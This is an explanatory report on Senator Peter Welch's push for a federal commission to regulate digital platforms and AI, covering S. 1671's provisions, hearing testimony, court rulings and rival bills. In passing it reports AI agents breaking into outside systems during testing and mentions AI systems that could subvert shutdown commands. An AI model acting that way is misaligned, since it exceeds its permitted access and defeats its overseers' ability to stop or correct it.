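# Senator Peter Welch on a Federal Agency for Digital Platforms and AI

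## Who Peter Welch is and why he wants a technology agency

Peter Welch, a Democrat, represented Vermont in the US House of Representatives from 2007 to 2023 and has served in the Senate since January 2023. He has taken part in the Senate's debates on artificial intelligence (AI) through two committees. In his first years as a senator he served on the Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and communications. He also sits on the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee for intellectual property, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Highlights Bills to Support Farmers, Protect Creators* (2026). His two main technology proposals are a new federal agency to regulate digital platforms and AI, and the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners find out whether a company used their work to train an AI model.

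The agency would be an independent commission. Most federal departments answer to a single secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. An independent commission has several members who serve fixed terms, and Congress uses this form when it wants an agency's decisions to be somewhat independent of the White House. Examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. Congress passes a statute that gives the commission a purpose and limits its powers. The commission then writes detailed rules that bind companies much as a law does. Welch's case depends heavily on the commission's ability to revise those rules without a new statute.

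Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it lapses. Its sponsors then have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee. This has already happened once to the Digital Platform Commission Act, the bill that would create Welch's agency, so there are versions from 2022 and 2023.

### The proposal from 2019 to 2024

The idea of a platform regulator predates Welch's bill. Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that works on communications and technology policy, set out a plan for one in his 2019 book *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*. In May 2022 Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, introduced a bill to create such a regulator. Welch, then in the House, followed that month with a version that Public Knowledge called "nearly identical". When Public Knowledge praised the bill,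 it was partly praising its own design, since it traced the bill's concepts to Feld's book and credited the advocacy of several of its own staff.

Feld argued in the group's statement that since the nineteenth century Congress has responded to industrial change by creating expert regulators for particular sectors, and that digital platforms had become important enough to the economy and to democracy to need one. He wanted a "cop on the beat" that could act against dark patterns (screen designs that steer users toward choices they would not otherwise make) and examine algorithms for signs that a platform favors its own products. He added that the European Union had acted on such harms while the United States lagged. His statement did not mention AI. The agency was at first a response to the power of large platforms, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, six months after the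 two bills.

Welch's House bill lapsed in January 2023, in the same days that he moved to the Senate. On 16 May 2023 he told a Judiciary subcommittee that he and Bennet would bring the proposal back that year, and on 18 May they introduced it together in the Senate as S. 1671. (The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has Welch saying that Bennet "didn't" introduce the bill in 2022. This must be a slip or a mishearing, since Public Knowledge described Bennet's bill as the earlier of the two.)

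In January 2024 the two senators wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had held the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on how Congress should respond to AI, the previous autumn. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, who had their own bill for a technology commission, also signed the letter. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) argued that fifteen years of piecemeal regulation had failed. They wrote that platforms had damaged children's mental health, eroded privacy, and used network effects (a service's tendency to grow more valuable as more people join it) to make their position unassailable. They added that the same companies now stood to profit from AI, which could make these problems worse.

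The senators warned Schumer that "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI" and neglect the wider industry. They wrote that separate laws on privacy, competition, national security and online safety would leave gaps in enforcement, and that dividing the work among existing agencies would create a patchwork that very rich companies could exploit. They wanted one agency with continuous responsibility for the whole sector. They treated AI as a new activity of companies that had already done harm, a description that fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which did not grow out of search or social media.

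### The argument at the May 2023 hearing

Welch gave the fullest account of his reasons at the 16 May 2023 hearing of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Welch, who was a member of the full committee but not the subcommittee, sat through the entire session and spoke last in the first round of questions.

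Welch said AI is an extraordinary technology that is generally agreed to have the potential to transform society as much as the printing press did. He said nobody knows what will happen, but all three witnesses had expressed fear of what bad actors would do without rules. After serving in both chambers, he had concluded that "it's impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". He therefore said the country absolutely has to have an agency for social media and AI, with a scope that Congress defines. Without one, he said, "we really don't have much of a defense against the bad stuff".

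The first two points would support almost any kind of law, including a ban on certain uses or a right to sue. The third supports an agency in particular. If the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate, a detailed statute will soon be out of date, whereas a commission can keep amending its rules. This seems contradictory, because a Congress too slow to regulate AI must still be able to define the regulator's powers. Welch did not address this directly, but his proposal implies a division of labor in which Congress sets a general mandate at long intervals and the agency handles the ongoing regulation.

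Welch offered only his own experience as evidence for the third point, though his colleagues had supplied more that morning. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said in his opening remarks that Congress is not designed for rapid change and that the Senate exists to slow things down. His example was the abuse of children through social media, an issue that he said had waited almost two decades for attention. The committee had unanimously approved four bills on it the week before. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". These remarks are good evidence that Congress is slow, but Welch offered none that an agency would be fast.

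A year later, at a Commerce subcommittee hearing on data security in May 2024, he put more weight on expertise. He said that even the members of Congress who know most about technology probably cannot keep up with it, citing changing hacking methods as an example. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Highlights Need for Independent Tech Agency* (2024), his remedy was a digital commission similar to the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, with enough staff and money to follow the field. When he asked the witnesses whether this would be wise, they pointed to states trying to set up their own privacy agencies and to what a national privacy standard would involve in practice.

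At that hearing, Welch also asked how a "small mom and pop business" could afford to meet a national standard for data protection. Prem Trivedi, policy director of the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, replied that such a standard should contain strong practices but give businesses of different sizes some flexibility in how they comply.

In 2023, Welch cited as precedents the independent commission Congress created when railroads were "running rampant" over the interests of farmers, and the SEC, which he said it created when Wall Street had no rules. The railroad regulator was the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, and the SEC followed in 1934, after the crash of 1929. The letter to Schumer instead listed the Food and Drug Administration (1906), the FCC (1934) and the Federal Aviation Administration (1958). Those three show Congress turning to specialists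 when an industry becomes complicated and dangerous, but only the FCC is an independent commission. A single official runs each of the other two, and both sit inside cabinet departments, so Welch's own two examples are closer to what he proposes.

They are also cases in which Congress acted after the damage was clear. "I think we're at that point now," Welch told the hearing. The comparison is straightforward for social media, where he and his colleagues could point to harms that had already happened, but for AI it was partly a forecast, because he had just said nobody knew how the technology would turn out. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who spoke shortly before him and mentioned the Bennet–Welch bill, used cars as his comparison. Cars solved one urban crisis and brought others, and several federal agencies now regulate them.

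Welch recalled that J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, had defended regulation for public health when the Senate was considering a railroad bill after the accident at East Palestine. But Welch also said it was a legitimate concern that rules can become cumbersome and get in the way, and he spent most of his remaining time asking the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency.

When Altman said that America had to continue to lead in AI, Welch agreed, and said this was why he would be more confident if the United States had its own agency than if it went straight into international discussions. He accepted that common rules were the eventual aim, but thought that starting with rules that work for Americans was "probably a more effective way to proceed". Altman disagreed about the order, replying that the country could do both, since the technology will affect people wherever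 companies develop it. Marcus had earlier called for international meetings "very quickly", alongside work at the federal level.

### The harms he has in mind

Welch listed six concerns at the 2023 hearing: privacy, bias, intellectual property, disinformation, economic transformation and safety. He called disinformation "in many ways" the biggest threat, because it "goes to the core of our capacity for self-governing". He seems to think that voters and legislators can correct most other harms once they recognize them, while disinformation damages their ability to recognize harms at all. When he later listed the interests that an agency should protect, he named only the first four concerns and left out safety and the economic effects, which he had said could be profound.

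Several of his narrower bills each address one of these concerns. The Digital Integrity in Democracy Act of 2025 deals with false election information on platforms, the closest match to the threat he ranked first. On intellectual property, he has the TRAIN Act, and in June 2026 he also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill by Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons on digital replicas of performers made without their consent (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch Calls for Support to Advance Bipartisan "NO FAKES Act"*, 2026).

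Other bills concern the government's own use of AI. While on the Commerce Committee, Welch introduced the Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act. It would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on the risks of AI in defense systems, including inaccuracy, weak cybersecurity, loss of privacy and harm to civilians, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Welch introduces new bill to examine risks of AI*. The Pentagon would also have to disclose which of these systems foreign entities had received or used. In December 2024, Welch and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico publicized the Trustworthy by Design Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set best-practice guidelines for federal agencies. That month, Welch and Ron Wyden of Oregon also asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, whether existing export controls can deal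 with AI's risks to national security and human rights, according to Welch's office.

On 19 March 2026, Welch introduced a bill on the federal courts with two Republicans, Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming. It would set up a task force of judicial experts to examine software that transcribes courtroom speech, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Wicker, Welch, Hageman Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Examine Use of AI* (2026). Like the AWARE Act, it calls for study and would place no duties on AI companies. The proposal for a regulator with power to write rules is far more ambitious and has remained separate.

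Welch has also defended the states' freedom to make their own rules. In January 2026 he joined Ed Markey of Massachusetts and nine other senators in backing a bill to stop the Trump administration from carrying out an executive order against state AI laws, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026). Although he wants a federal regulator, he has not supported removing state rules before one exists.

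Welch made no known statement in 2025 or 2026 on human extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop). The 2023 hearing barely covered these questions. Welch mentioned "safety concerns" without explaining them, and after he had finished, Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Welch's office described the Trustworthy by Design bill as a response to "realistic, short-term challenges", but this was a description of one bill's purpose and doesn't show what he thinks of longer-term dangers. In September 2026 Vermont's other senator, the independent Bernie Sanders, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial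 superintelligence* (2026).

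## What the Digital Platform Commission Act would do

The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which Bennet and Welch introduced in the Senate in May 2023 as S. 1671, would create a Federal Digital Platform Commission. The Commission would have authority over any digital platform whose services begin or arrive in the United States and affect interstate or foreign commerce. Its purposes include promoting competition, protecting consumers, and ensuring that platforms' algorithmic processes are "fair, transparent, and safe". The bill defines an algorithmic process as a computation on personal or other data that makes a decision, generates content, or selects or orders what a user sees. The Commission would have to determine what fairness or safety requires of any particular company.

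### The Commission and its staff

The president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose one as chair. Each would serve a five-year term and could stay until a successor took office. No party could hold more than three seats, and three commissioners would make a quorum. The bill has no clause limiting the president's power to dismiss a commissioner, so the commission's protection against White House pressure would come mainly from the fixed terms and the party limit.

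Commissioners, employees and their immediate families could not own shares in, or work for, a company that the Commission significantly regulates or one in direct and substantial competition with such a company. The Commission could waive this rule for an employee with a minimal interest if it published a notice, but not for a commissioner. Commissioners could hold no other job while in office. The bill itself does not restrict what they do afterward, so a commissioner could leave to work for a platform, subject to the general federal restrictions on lobbying by former officials.

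Welch's bill tries to make up for the lack of expertise in Congress mostly through a hiring preference. The Commission would give priority, "to the extent practicable", to people with a background in fields such as computer science, data science and technology policy. It would have a research office of at least 20 dedicated employees, and it could train unpaid volunteers, such as software engineers, to watch for violations. Most staff would come under ordinary civil service laws. The bill offers engineers no special pay scale, which could make it hard to hire people AI companies also want.

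Much of this work overlaps with that of existing agencies. Senator Michael Bennet's office (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department lack the expert staff for sustained regulation, have to cover the whole economy, and have only reacted to the problems that large technology companies cause. The bill would still leave their powers in place. The new Commission would have to sign agreements with both, and with the FCC, on areas where their authority overlaps. Any federal agency looking into the effects of platforms on consumers, competition or democratic institutions would also have to consult the Commission. If those agreements worked badly, companies would face the patchwork of regulators that the senators complained about to Schumer, plus the new Commission.

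### From draft to rule

The Commission could set standards for platforms, such as what they must disclose about their recommendation systems. It could start the process on its own, after a petition from the public or a platform, or after a vote of the Code Council, an 18-member advisory body. Six members would represent digital platforms, and at least three of those six would represent systemically important platforms, which the Commission would designate for extra rules because of their wide effects. Another six would be academics, staff of public-interest groups and other experts without commercial ties. The remaining six would be technical experts in fields such as engineering and machine learning. The Commission's chair would appoint all members to three-year terms, subject to the Commission's approval.

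The platform representatives could not win a vote on their own, because the other members would outnumber them two to one and could not have a significant financial interest in the industry. But a platform representative would always be the Council's chair or vice chair, because the two posts would alternate each year between that group and the public-interest group.

The Council would take comments from anyone interested and publish them. Between 180 and 360 days after the process starts, it would vote on whether to recommend a draft, and members who disagreed could attach their own views. The Commission would then invite public comments for 45 to 90 days. It could adopt the draft, reject it or adopt it with changes, and would have to explain its choice publicly. To make a code binding, it would follow the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers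 comments before making it final. It would have to review each code at least every five years.

The Council's work and the comment period would together take between 225 and 450 days. That is quick by the standards of Congress, but AI companies release new models several times a year. Section 9 would also let the Commission make rules more quickly, without the Council. In either case the Commission would write the final rule, since the Council could only make recommendations.

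Platforms could petition the Commission for relief from a rule. The Commission would have 18 months to grant the request, or 21 with an extension, and the petition would fail if it did not act in that time. If the Commission agreed not to apply one of its rules, state commissions could no longer enforce that rule. The bill has no broader clause overriding state law, so it is consistent with Welch's later defense of state AI laws.

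### What the Commission must do and what it may do

The Commission's first deadlines would fall 180 days after the Senate confirmed three commissioners. By then, it would have to finish one set of rules, start on another, and decide whether to write several more.

| Subject | What the Commission would have to do within 180 days |
|---|---|
| Age-appropriate design code | Adopt it by rule |
| Age verification standards | Begin developing them |
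| Data portability and interoperability | Decide whether to make rules |
| Fairness, auditing and explainability of algorithms | Decide whether to make rules |
| Public risk assessments, and disclosures that let outsiders audit them | Decide whether to make rules |
| Openness about terms of service and content moderation | Decide whether to make rules |
| Access for people with disabilities | Decide whether to make rules |

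The age-appropriate design code would set design and data privacy standards for the companies the Commission chose to cover and prohibit certain design features. Axios noted in *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) that the code and the age verification standards were new in the 2023 version, and that Britain and California already had such codes.

The five subjects on which the Commission must decide whether to make rules concern only systemically important platforms. Data portability would let users take their data to another service, and interoperability would let different services exchange data. Rules on explainability would make platforms explain how their algorithms reach results. The risk assessments would cover the spread of harmful content and the platform's response to it. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), described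 the bill as requiring certain platforms to carry out audits and public risk assessments. The text is weaker than that, because the Commission could consider such rules, reject them all and still meet its obligation.

The Commission would have to designate a platform as systemically important if it met four conditions. The platform must be open to the public on one side, operate mainly across state or national borders, and have "significant engagement among users", for example through groups or shared posts. Its operations must also have significant economic, social or political effects nationwide. The Commission would define those effects by rule. In doing so, it could consider the platform's market power, its number of daily users, its influence on the spread of news, the harm to a person excluded from it, and how much small businesses depend on it to reach customers.

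Even without further rules, the Commission could demand annual reports from a designated company. A company that failed to file one would owe $10,000 a day for the first 30 days. For each day after that, the Commission could set the amount, up to 1 percent of the company's global revenue in the previous year.

Designated platforms would also have to notify the Commission of large mergers that they already have to report to the FTC and the Justice Department. Those two agencies would have to give "substantial weight" to the Commission's recommendation, and could cite it as grounds for rejecting a merger that broke no antitrust law but conflicted with one of the Commission's purposes, such as a diversity of views. This would be a large change, since American merger review is otherwise based on harm to competition.

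### Investigation, penalties and the courts

Section 14 would let the Commission inquire into how any digital platform manages its business and obtain "full and complete information" from the platform and from companies that control it or that it controls. Vetted academics from nonprofit institutions could study some of this data through a pilot program with safeguards for personal information and business interests.

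If the Commission believed that someone had violated the act or was about to, it could order them to stop or refrain, or to compensate victims. A platform that knowingly broke the law would also owe a civil penalty, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. The Commission would set the penalty high enough to deter future violations, up to a yearly total of 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the previous year.

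People who believed that a platform had harmed them could sue it in federal court or complain to the Commission, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The Commission would forward each complaint to the platform, which could make amends or reply. If the platform did not satisfy the complaint, the Commission would have to investigate. It could not dismiss a complaint for lack of direct damage to the person who filed it, and it would have 180 days from the complaint to finish any investigation into whether a practice was lawful. The largest platforms have billions of users, so investigating complaints could take up much of the staff's time.

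A company that objected to a decision would have 30 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals in Washington or the one where the company is based. The court could suspend the decision while it heard the case. It would review the decision using the Commission's record and apply the usual standard for federal agencies, setting aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal authority. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

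The bill would authorize $100 million for the Commission in fiscal year 2023, $200 million in 2024, $300 million in 2025, $450 million in 2026 and $500 million in each year from 2027 to 2032, totaling $4.05 billion over ten years. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At least five years after the act became law, the president would set up a ten-member panel to study the Commission's record and recommend whether it should continue. Party leaders in Congress would choose eight of the members.

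### How far the bill reaches AI

Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch widened two definitions in 2023 to cover generative AI. The 2022 bill defined an algorithmic process as one that determines how a platform presents information, such as posts or search results, to its users, according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) from Bennet's office. The 2023 bill added processes that make decisions or generate content, and extended "digital platform" to services that offer users content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes". *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023), from Nextgov, accordingly described the agency as a regulator of both digital platforms and AI providers.

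The bill still regulates digital platforms, so it covers an AI system only if the system is a digital platform or part of one. No agency or court has interpreted the bill's definitions, so any conclusion about whether it covers a particular kind of AI is an interpretation of the text.

A public chatbot is the easiest case, because it is an online service that offers users algorithm-generated content. Yet the definition describes an intermediary that facilitates interactions "between users" *and* between users and a business or the service itself. A strict reading of "and" would exclude a chatbot whose users never interact with one another. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, since they added the words about generated content in the same sentence, but a company could use that reading to fight regulation in court.

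Even if the Commission won that argument, it might not be able to designate the chatbot as systemically important, because designation requires significant engagement among users. A service with group chats or a public feed could qualify, but one that offered only private conversations with a model probably could not, however many people used it. Without the designation, any auditing and explainability rules for systemically important platforms would not apply to the chatbot. The Commission would have to rely on its general power to make rules for platforms, which is broad but includes no specific instructions about AI.

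The bill would be harder to apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model may be an algorithmic process, but it does not connect members of the public with anyone. If the developer also ran a public chatbot, the Commission could use its investigative powers to ask about the internal model, but its power to make rules for that model is doubtful. The bill would probably not cover a developer with no public service. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023, because AI agents can do harm before the public has any access to them. In September 2026 AI companies disclosed new incidents in which agents had broken into outside systems during testing, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

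Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. A website that hosts models from many developers would fit the definition of a digital platform well, since it connects users with those developers. The Commission could therefore make rules for the site. But someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer is not using an online service, and the bill gives the Commission no authority over that copy. A company that built a public chatbot on the model would be in the same position as any other chatbot provider, unless it was small enough to be exempt. The bill exempts small platform businesses and leaves the Small Business Administration to define them, so a small company with a very capable model might not be covered.

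### Licensing and the 2026 proposal

Sections 9 to 17 of S. 1671, which cover the Commission's powers to make rules, investigate and enforce, include no power to license an AI system or approve it before release, though Welch has likened AI systems at a hearing to nuclear reactors, which need a license and independent tests. The word "licensee" appears once in the bill, in a sentence in section 6 about sending out copies of reports. It probably comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which has a nearly identical sentence and under which the FCC licenses broadcasters.

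The Commission could issue an order against someone who "will violate" the act, which is the closest the bill comes to advance control. If the Commission had already made a safety rule for chatbots, it could use this power to stop a company from releasing one that would break the rule. But it would have to find out about the problem first, whereas under a licensing system the company has to satisfy the regulator before it can proceed. The independent audits mentioned in the bill would check platforms' reports on harmful content, a much narrower task than testing what a model can do.

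The Senate referred S. 1671 to the Commerce Committee, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. On 23 September 2026 Bennet and Welch released a new proposal. According to a news release from Bennet that Targeted News Service carried, it would let a "Federal Digital Commission" review frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) before release and pause the release of any that lacked the necessary safeguards. The limit on penalties would still be 15 percent of the previous year's global revenue. The news release described the agency's first aim as preventing catastrophic AI risk, which Welch had barely discussed in 2023.

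Review before release is much closer to how the government regulates nuclear reactors. It would matter most for downloadable models, because no agency can recall every copy once a developer has published the weights. It may do less about models that companies keep for internal use, since the power to pause applies to releases.

It is less clear whether the new version has been formally introduced. Keith (2026) reported in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* that the senators had reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in the Senate, but Bennet's release called it a proposal, which senators can publish without introducing a bill. The difference matters little in practice, because any bill from this Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027. The proposal also came at a bad time for AI legislation. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that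 same month to speed two AI safety bills through the chamber.

Bennet has been the lead sponsor of every Senate version. His term and Welch's both last until January 2029, but Bennet entered the 2026 race for governor of Colorado and would have to leave the Senate to take that office. Welch could introduce the bill again in the next Congress with or without him.

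## Objections to a new agency and rival plans

At the May 2023 hearing, Welch argued for an agency and then asked the three witnesses what its "perils" would be. Their answers, and a warning from Senator Richard Blumenthal a few minutes later, are useful for evaluating the Digital Platform Commission Act.

### The dangers the witnesses named

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that an agency might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also warned that it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a start-up couldn't. He wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, though he conceded that a smaller model can still cause great harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

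The bill answers concerns about start-ups fairly well. It exempts small platform businesses and tells the Commission to tailor its rules to a platform's size and dominance. The Commission could also decline to regulate whole classes of platforms because of their size, revenue or market share, and reverse that decision later. These provisions all concern the company and its market, whereas Altman suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that a licensing law could be based on the computing power that goes into a model or, preferably, on what the model can do, such as manipulate people or help create new biological agents. That approach would also cover small developers of dangerous models.

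The bill addresses competition with China only through a finding that the United States gives up its historic role in setting technical standards by failing to regulate. That finding does not address the concern that the country could fall behind in building the technology, which could happen even if its standards were admired. Under a nonbinding passage, the Commission should balance risks "against other interests", but no clause requires it to estimate how much a rule would delay American companies.

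Gary Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to regulate. He feared a result like "greenwashing", where little changes except that the rules keep small competitors out. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said later that federal agencies had behaved this way for a hundred years. In an earlier exchange that shows how capture can begin, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the safety rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his job, but offered to recommend people who could administer them.

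The bill guards against capture mainly by limiting shareholdings and outside jobs and by giving industry a minority of seats on the Code Council. The Council would also have to meet in public every month. But the Commission could accept unconditional gifts and donations, subject to conflict-of-interest rules that it would write itself. The Council's six industry seats are for representatives of "digital platforms", a term that excludes exempt small businesses. Start-ups would therefore seem to have no industry seat, while the largest platforms would have at least three, which is close to what Marcus feared.

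Christina Montgomery of IBM worried that companies would escape responsibility for harm they were already causing, such as election misinformation. She said they had to be accountable now, "agency or no agency". Welch took this as a reference to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The bill does not change Section 230. It would let people sue platforms for breaking the act or the Commission's rules, but the act puts few direct duties on platforms, so people would have few grounds to sue until the Commission had written rules.

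Hawley proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, instead of a new agency. Marcus objected that litigation "can take a decade or more" and that existing law has gaps, for example on copyright and large-scale misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, and the bill would provide for both them and an agency.

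Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, raised the problem of expertise. Congress could create ten new agencies, he told the witnesses, but without money and scientific staff "you guys will run circles around them". He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. The bill's hiring preference, research office and grants for outside research address the shortage of expertise. Its pay rules do not, because they put the commissioners and the managing director, but not the engineers, on the SEC's pay scale, which is higher than the ordinary federal one. Blumenthal's objection mostly stands, because the engineers would have to do the work he thought agencies did badly.

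### The case for existing regulators

Montgomery preferred to regulate AI "where it's touching people and society", with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or an AI tool made the decision.

Relying on existing agencies makes most sense where the harm depends on the setting. Bank supervisors understand lending, and the Food and Drug Administration knows how to test a medical device. A program that reads X-rays has little in common with one that ranks job applicants, apart from the underlying technique. Existing agencies can also act now, using powers that the courts have already interpreted. The Commission would first need a statute, a budget and at least three confirmed members.

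General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Senator Mazie Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or produce something like election fraud, which makes AI hard to sort by use. Cory Booker added that nobody knows all the high-risk uses in advance. It is also unclear which existing regulator would be responsible when a model breaks into outside computers during its developer's own tests. Montgomery herself told Booker she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialized agency. The argument for existing regulators is convincing for most applications of AI, but much less so for the general-purpose models behind them.

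### The free-speech objection

S. 1671 would let a federal agency influence what people see online through rules on content moderation, risk assessments and "harmful" bias in algorithms. The sponsors list disinformation and hate speech among the harms that justify the bill, and expertise in disinformation is one of the qualifications for the Code Council's six public-interest seats. But much of what people call disinformation is lawful speech in the United States. A platform that feared the bill's large penalties might remove lawful posts because it guessed that the Commission wanted them gone.

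The courts would probably take this objection seriously. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression that the First Amendment protects. It also said a state cannot justify interfering by seeking a better balance of views. That goal looks very similar to one of the Commission's purposes, which is to promote a marketplace of ideas "with a diversity of views". The FCC, one of Welch's models, is a poor precedent. The Court has allowed closer regulation of broadcasters partly because broadcast frequencies are scarce, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) it declined to apply that reasoning to the internet.

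In the bill's defense, the Code Council could only recommend rules, and the chair could fill its public-interest seats with experts on privacy or competition. Rules that only require disclosure would also be easier to defend in court than rules about how a platform ranks posts. But S. 1671 borrows some of its language from the Communications Act of 1934 and does not include that act's clause denying the FCC any power of censorship. Adding a similar clause would be easy and would answer part of the objection.

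### Whether the Commission could be independent

Fears of political pressure on speech have been harder to dismiss since *Trump v. Slaughter* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), decided six to three on 29 June. President Trump had fired the two Democrats on the FTC in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court struck down that limit and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him.

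According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court counted three activities as executive: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in federal court. The Federal Digital Platform Commission would do all three. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new technology agency could not claim.

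Like S. 1671, the SEC and FCC statutes do not limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, but lawyers had long assumed that courts would read such a limit into them. After *Slaughter*, Welch cannot rely on that assumption, and adding an explicit clause would probably not help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, named the FCC and the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. If she is right, the president might be able to dismiss the Commission's technical staff as easily as its members.

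The bill's party limit would give little protection, because one party may hold three seats, which is enough for a quorum. A president could dismiss the two members from the other party, leave their seats empty, and still have a working commission made up entirely of his own party.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's influence over a commission with quorum rules or supermajority votes. If the Commission needed four votes to adopt a rule, the president's party could not act alone, but any two members could block a rule. The service warns that such requirements could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all, and speed is Welch's main reason for wanting a commission.

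Congress could instead create a body to advise it. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Experts in such a body could be protected from dismissal by the president, but they could not write binding rules for companies. It seems Congress must now choose between an independent adviser and a regulator whose members the president can dismiss.

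Welch's argument can withstand the loss of independence because it rests mainly on speed and expertise. A commission that answers to the president could still employ good engineers and revise its rules often. The majority in *Slaughter* doubted that independence helps much and denied that it leads to "a promised land of technocratic governance". The ruling matters more for the power to pause model releases that Bennet and Welch proposed three months later. A president could dismiss commissioners for pausing a favored company's model or for refusing to pause a rival's.

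### How broadly it could write rules

A second ruling would limit the Commission's freedom to interpret its own statute. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, a year after Bennet and Welch introduced S. 1671. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. The Court based its decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which S. 1671 requires courts to apply when they review the Commission.

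If a company argued that its chatbot was not a "digital platform", a court would not have to defer to the Commission's reading of that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case where the bill expressly gives it a choice, as it does in having the Commission define the nationwide effects that make a platform systemically important. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such decisions within limits. An AI rule that relied only on the goal of "safe" algorithms would be more vulnerable. The Court has also required clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic or political significance, notably in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

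Welch's argument implies that Congress would leave many of the details to the agency, and together these decisions make that harder. Congress could still create a powerful AI regulator, but it would have to spell out more of the regulator's powers itself, and Welch doubts that Congress can keep up with the technology.

### Rival designs

Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced a competing commission bill in July 2023. The *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would amend the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, to create a platform regulator responsible for competition, transparency, privacy and national security. It goes further than S. 1671 by requiring dominant platforms to hold a federal license, which the regulator could revoke for repeated serious misconduct. But it still mainly targets large platform companies.

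According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence or have dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

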